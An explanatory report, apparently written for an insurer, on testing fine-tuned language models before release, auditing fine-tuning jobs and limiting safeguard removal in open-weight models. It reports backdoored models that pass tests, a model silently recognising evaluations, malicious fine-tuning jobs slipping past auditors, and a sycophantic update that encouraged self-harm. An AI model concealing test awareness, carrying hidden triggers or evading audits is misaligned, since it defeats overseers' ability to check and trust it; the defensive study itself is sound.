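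Two judges can also disagree because they measure different things. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, while SORRY-Bench's judge checks for compliance. A response that discusses a plan and explains why it is dangerous can count as compliance without being harmful. The compliance rate was generally higher than the harmfulness rate, and for the smallest Llama model, the two often moved in opposite directions during training.

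The choice of test set can matter just as much. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on school mathematics, was safer than its starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of requests with clearly harmful intent. A company that ran only one of these tests could have concluded that fine-tuning made the model safer or less safe, depending on which test it ran.

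The insurer can limit these problems in four ways:

- Use at least two test sets and two judges, and decide before training which result determines the release.
- Have people label about 200 answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them, and all the answers on which the judges disagree.
- Count meaningless answers separately. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, which is how surprising another language model finds the text.
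- Keep the judge's version and instructions fixed. If either changes, judge the base model's stored answers again.

### Behaviour that appears only outside the test

A model with a backdoor can pass all these checks, because it answers normally when a request lacks the trigger. Testing more requests does not help if none contains the trigger. The 1% limit from 300 clean answers applies only to requests like those 300. A trigger scanner can supplement the comparison.

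A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Test requests are often short, openly harmful and unlike what customers write. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test but did not say so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

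None of this evidence comes from a customer service model, and a model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. But making tests realistic takes little extra effort. The insurer can place harmful requests in the middle of ordinary claims conversations, with customers' usual spelling mistakes, policy numbers and changes of subject. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a similar change to Petri, its tool for automated behaviour tests, which now uses more realistic scenarios that models are less likely to recognise as tests.

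### What monitors of internal activity can add

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discovered the unspoken beliefs by translating a model's internal numbers into text. One language model describes the numbers, and a second tries to reconstruct them from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about what the original model was processing. Because training does not directly reward truthful explanations, the team checked its findings with other methods.

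Such a tool can raise an alarm when a model's answer looks harmless but its internal activity does not. Anthropic now puts more effort into this because more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the outputs may catch fewer problems (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translations in its products, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

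The insurer could use these methods because it holds the weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for popular open models. However, fine-tuning changes a model's internal numbers, so a translator trained on the base model might be inaccurate for the fine-tuned one. A simpler option is a probe like the ones Cao and colleagues used. In models whose refusals had weakened, those probes separated harmful from harmless requests less well just before the answer. The insurer could check that separation for each new adapter in minutes. Either tool can help it choose which conversations a person should read, but it should never use a reassuring result to dismiss a failed test of behaviour.

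### A release procedure for the insurer

The insurer can combine these checks into eight steps:

1. Set the limits before training, as NIST's control on quality metrics also requires, and record who may approve an exception.
2. Run all the tests on the base model and store the answers.
3. Train the adapter, then record the hashes of the adapter, base model, system prompt and filter settings as one version.
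4. Run the same tests on that version, with and without the filters.
5. Give the results to a reviewer outside the training team, who can refuse the release. The reviewer also runs a second set of requests that the team has never seen.
6. If the version fails, find the cause and train again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
7. Store the approved version next to the previous one, and practise switching between them.
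8. Release it to 5% of customers for a week, then to everyone.

These are possible limits, with invented numbers:

| Test | Base model | Limit for release |
|---|---|---|
| 500 harmful requests | 15 unsafe answers | 20 |
| 300 harmless but similar requests | 12 refusals | 18 |
| 300 attempts to obtain another customer's details | 0 successes | 0 |
| Harmful requests in each other language | 4% unsafe answers | 6% |
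| Policy questions | 70% correct | At least 90% correct |

The reviewer's hidden requests matter most when the team trains several adapters. An assistant whose true rate of unsafe answers is 5% has an 18% chance of meeting the first limit. If the team trains five adapters with that same rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.82⁵, or 63%. The team would then release that adapter with an accurately reported but misleading test result. Fixing the number of attempts limits this effect. GradShield, the filtering method of Hu and colleagues, similarly rejects the customer's training request if a set number of filtering rounds does not produce a model that passes.

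The insurer has to repeat the tests after every new adapter, merge, compression or update of the base model. Merging can change the rounding of the weights. Compression changes them more, and a study cited by Fraser and colleagues suggests that storing weights at two bits creates more safety weaknesses than storing them at four or eight. An updated base model needs a new adapter and new base results. The insurer also has to repeat the tests after changing the system prompt or the filters, even though the weights stay the same.

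An organisation should also check each new version against the original limits. If the insurer compared each version only with the previous one and allowed the rate of unsafe answers to rise by one percentage point each time, 12 monthly updates could raise the rate from 3% to 15% without any version failing a test.

### Monitoring and rollback

Customers will ask things that the test did not cover, so after release the insurer should track how often its filters block an answer, how often the assistant refuses, and how often customers complain. Staff should also read a random sample of conversations each week to look for unsafe answers that the filters missed. The insurer can also send a fixed set of 50 test requests to the live assistant every night. A sudden change in the answers might mean that somebody has replaced a file or changed a setting.

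An alarm also needs a limit. Suppose the output filter normally blocks two of the assistant's 10,000 daily answers. If these blocks occur independently, seven or more in one day would happen by chance about once in 220 days. The insurer could use seven as the level at which it restores the previous version before investigating. It should do the same after a single confirmed leak of another customer's details.

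Rollback means loading the previous approved version, including its system prompt and filter settings. Deploying a new adapter requires two approvals, but one person on duty should be able to restore an old one, since waiting for a colleague prolongs the harm. The team should keep the logs and the faulty adapter for the investigation, and add the requests that caused the problem to the test set. If the stored version also has the fault, the insurer can use the base model with policy documents in the prompt, or send customers to its staff.

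### Do fine-tuning services test their customers' models?

OpenAI and Microsoft both test fine-tuned models for safety, but their published descriptions omit much that customers would want to know. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company checks all fine-tuned models. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through the service, the job log recorded a safety evaluation, and the resulting models complied with fewer harmful requests than the base model. The team took this as a sign that OpenAI had added safeguards, but outsiders could not tell whether these acted during or after training.

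Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* gives more detail about its tests for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Before training, the service checks the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and looks for the same four kinds of content. If the model exceeds the limit for any of them, the customer cannot deploy it and does not pay for the training. Customers cannot change the limits, and Microsoft stores only the verdict.

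The insurer would learn little about its own risks from a pass on this test. The four categories don't cover fraud, invented policy terms or leaks of personal details, and a model could become noticeably worse while staying below the limit. The result can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. A customer reported in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, that a model had failed the safety test after training on data and settings that had passed earlier. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

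OpenAI's fine-tuning service is also closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI also plans to shut down its platform for running customers' own tests on 30 November 2026. Customers should therefore keep their test requests, base-model answers and results on their own systems.

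An organisation should also check with the provider before sending it hundreds of harmful requests. While Fraser and colleagues were testing their GPT-4o-mini models, OpenAI flagged their account for "Political Campaigning", almost certainly because of ten SORRY-Bench requests about promoting political beliefs. The team could not resolve this in time, so they finished the test without those ten requests.

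## What limits deliberate removal of safeguards through fine-tuning?

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can check its customers, restrict how they train, inspect each job and monitor how the finished model is used. In one experiment, an AI auditor caught 56% of malicious training jobs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These controls stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train it on their own machines. The developer can still make the safeguards harder to undo, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving material out gave much stronger protection in tests on biology, but it lowered one leading model's hacking score only modestly. No method fully prevents removal, so people disagree about which models developers should release.

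### What a fine-tuning service can control

Harmless training data can weaken refusals by accident, but some customers want the refusals gone. A service can act at four points:

- Customer verification: the provider confirms a customer's identity and purpose before it accepts a job. A real company has an account and a reputation to lose, and a banned customer finds it harder to return. Verification does little against a dishonest employee of a genuine customer, or a thief with a stolen login.
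- Limits on training: the provider chooses which models customers can train, and can cap the learning rate and the number of passes. It can also add its own safety examples to every job and keep the adapter on its own servers. Tight limits get in the way of researchers and customers with unusual tasks.
- Review of the whole job: the provider examines the complete dataset and compares the model before and after training. At the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, found that checking training examples one by one is not sufficient.
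- Monitoring in use: the provider screens requests and answers for misuse and can suspend the customer. This can catch a model that passed every earlier check, but only after somebody has started using it. The provider's software also has to read the customer's traffic, so the insurer would need to cover that in its contract and privacy notices.

### How well do auditing models catch malicious jobs?

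*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI agent that reviews whole training jobs. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, can read the dataset and question both the original and the fine-tuned model. It uses what it finds in the data to choose its questions, then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses the score at which to block the model.

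They tried the agent on 13 models that they had trained through OpenAI's service. Eight came from published attacks whose data passed basic content moderation, and five came from harmless datasets. With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times. The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that raised an alarm, at three false-alarm rates:

| What the auditor could do | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
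|---|---|---|---|
| Question the two models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run a standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data, question the models and adapt the safety test to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summarise the whole dataset and run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Read the data and question the models, with ten audits pooled | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

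Standard tests did badly because some of these models behave normally until somebody asks in a particular way. An auditor that has read the training data can often work out how to ask.

The fully equipped auditor did best at a 1% false-alarm rate, but its detection rate fell to 6.2% when the team allowed no false alarms. It had given a harmless job a score of 9, so only a 10 could count as a detection, and it seldom gave any job a 10. A pooled version, in which a further agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving its own score, was more stable. Its detection rate with no false alarms was 49.4%, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools, but it takes more than ten times as much work.

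These false-alarm rates are rough because they come from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so 1% means a single false alarm. Even with a true rate of 1%, the auditor would wrongly flag about 18 harmless jobs for each malicious one it caught if one job in 1,000 were malicious. Most alarms would then be false, as with backdoor scanners, so a person would have to review them before the provider punished anybody.

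Some of the false alarms were partly justified, because the auditor had noticed that harmless training, including on the Alpaca instructions, weakened the model's refusals. The insurer's 20,000 conversations could trigger an alarm for the same reason. The insurer would then need the provider to explain the alarm, because a real loss of safety behaviour calls for a different response from a mistaken accusation.

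If each malicious job had an independent 44% chance of passing, a customer who could submit three would have an 82% chance of getting at least one through. A provider should therefore record each verified customer's failed audits and limit further attempts. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could frequently evade their detector. Their auditor is a 2025 model, and newer models may do better, though attackers can use them too.

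### Why these controls do not bind open-weight models

All four controls depend on the provider holding the weights. The insurer's customers have to go through any filters it puts around its assistant, but somebody who downloads the same base model can run it without any filter. That person needs no account, so the original developer cannot verify them, suspend them or see what they do.

A developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI could not do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. It also reports that people have fine-tuned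 thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

Casper and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can therefore only try to make removal slow, expensive or unrewarding enough that fewer people do it.

### Harder-to-undo training and missing knowledge

One approach is to train the finished model so that its safeguards resist later changes. Vaccine and Booster belong to this family. So does circuit breaking, which trains adapters to disrupt how the model processes dangerous text. For harmless text, training keeps the model's internal numbers as they were. For dangerous text, it pushes the new numbers h′ away from the old ones h until they are at right angles:

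h · h′ / (|h| × |h′|) = 0

The value is 1 when the two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they have no direction in common. The model then has trouble using what it knows about the subject. But much of the knowledge may still be in the weights, and further training can restore access to it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning consistently undid earlier methods of this family within several hundred training steps.

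*Deep Ignorance* tested the alternative, which is never to teach the model the dangerous material. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 biology documents.
2. A simple program searched the training data and set aside every document with two or more of those terms.
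3. In the strict version, the team deleted all of these documents, about 8.4% of those for the main stage of pre-training and 9.4% of those for a shorter final stage.
4. In the milder version, a small classifier re-examined the documents set aside from the final stage and restored the ones that looked harmless, which cut the deletions there to 5%.

Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The team then compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one that had circuit breaking:

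| | Circuit breaking | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| When a developer can do it | After training | Before pre-training |
| Further training on the dangerous subject | Protection failed more than ten times sooner | Resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens |
| Further training on harmless text | Protection failed quickly | No change |
| Prompts that contain the dangerous information | Model still answered poorly | Model could use the information |
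| General knowledge | Little effect | Little effect |

The third row of results matters to the insurer. Its fine-tuning may weaken the assistant's refusals, but training on 20,000 conversations about insurance policies cannot give the assistant knowledge of pathogens that the base model lacked.

Filtering and circuit breaking worked better together than either did alone, because each covered a weakness of the other. No combination of defenses withstood an attack that both trained the model further and put the filtered-out information in the prompt. This failure is less serious because someone who already has the information gains less from the model. Adding false biology documents to the training data gave no clear extra protection.

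The resistance has limits too. The longest test used 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the model's original training data, and took 17 hours on two chips. A well-funded group could go much further. The models were also small, and the tests measured knowledge of biology rather than the ability to use it. That knowledge was also hard to measure. On the public multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team removed questions that models could guess.

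Casper and colleagues find that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole technical field, but does not produce lasting changes in general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. Help with a false insurance claim needs no specialist knowledge, so filtering would hardly reduce it. Casper and colleagues also cite a version of filtering that proved ineffective in gpt-oss, and say it is still unclear whether filtering can separate attack skills from useful ones in cyber security.

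### What Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make that separation in October 2026. Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept general programming tasks. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company also trained a version with the security material left in, a comparison that developers rarely publish. Moonshot ran both versions on its own test of whether a model can exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software.

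*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, and a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%. Without the cuts, the new training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth.

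This suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes with ordinary programming skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, predict what it will do and keep testing ideas, and a good programming assistant does the same. A developer could remove more of this ability only by giving up some of the programming skill customers want.

The cuts may also have come too late to have a larger effect. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot started from a model that already had some of these skills. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data before pre-training began.

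Even the size of the fall is uncertain. The four scores exactly match 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks solved out of 21, though a test of 42 or 63 tasks would also fit. If the test has 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the cuts, which could easily be chance. K3's much lower score is probably not due to chance.

The comparison also cannot show how well the cuts would hold up under further training. Both scores are for models as Moonshot trained them, and someone with the weights could train the released model on security material again. The test does not measure whether the model refuses to help an attacker, or how much damage it could do outside a test.

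Outside evidence confirms that the released model is still very capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks and defence. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range.

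### Testing the worst version before release

A developer that cannot prevent people from modifying its model can at least find out what they could achieve. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber security, then tested the results (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). OpenAI did not release these versions.

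The company wanted to answer two questions, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

- Could somebody fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards? The company's internal safety group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not achieved this. The modified versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the level.
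- Would the release significantly advance what open models could do in biology? On most tests, another open model already scored about as well or better. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss might add a little biological capability.

Both results contributed to the decision to release the model. The method is sound because OpenAI has better training software and more expertise than almost anyone who might misuse the model. If its specialists cannot reach a dangerous level, most outsiders probably cannot either.

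However, the result applies only to the methods available at the time. The weights will still be in circulation when somebody finds a better way to train them or connects the model to better tools. OpenAI also evaluated its own model, covered only two subjects, and had a commercial interest in the result.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test on copies of Apertus 1.5 with refusals removed. Removing refusals shows what a model can already do. OpenAI's version also estimates what the model could learn, so it is a better guide to what a determined person might build.

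### Is open release justified if nobody can prevent removal?

Supporters of open release point to benefits that closed models cannot fully match. The insurer, for example, can keep medical details on its own machines and run any test it likes. Independent researchers can study models that are close to the best available, as they did after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Open models also give businesses an alternative to a few large suppliers. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders too, such as teams that check old software that rarely gets a security review.

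Anthropic, which sells closed models, and Nvidia both oppose blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed.

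The main argument against releasing model weights is that mistakes cannot be undone. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and nobody can withdraw them. In cyber security, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

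Closed models also carry risks. The auditor built by Egler and colleagues missed nearly half of the malicious fine-tuning jobs, and attackers can steal a model's weights. But a provider that discovers misuse can close the account, fix the model and watch for repeat attempts, whereas the developer of an open model can only improve the next one.

Much of the dispute is about what to compare a new model with. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss went far beyond existing open models. Moonshot's stated aim is that open models should not extend the limits of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. These comparisons are reasonable for a single release, because a dangerous person could use the existing model instead. But they set no upper limit over many releases, because every developer can truthfully say its model adds little while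 the ability available to everyone keeps rising. AISI found this pattern in its December 2026 results, where the gap between open and closed models had stayed about the same but open models had become more capable at cyber attacks.

A fixed limit, like OpenAI's "High" level, avoids that problem because it is based on what a modified model could do, regardless of how many similar models already exist. There is a strong case for releasing a model that stays well below such a limit in worst-case tests, because the benefits are real and the likely harm is small. Above the limit, a developer would have to show that defenders gain more than attackers, and soon enough. Open models trail closed ones by months, but that delay helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws, and owners of neglected software may not.

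Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages. The developer first offers a model through its own service, where it can watch for unexpected uses and still withdraw the model. It publishes the weights later. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its apps on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. The UK AI Security Institute published its test results in December, too late to affect the decision. A developer that wants outside tests to influence a release has to give testers access earlier or wait longer for their results.
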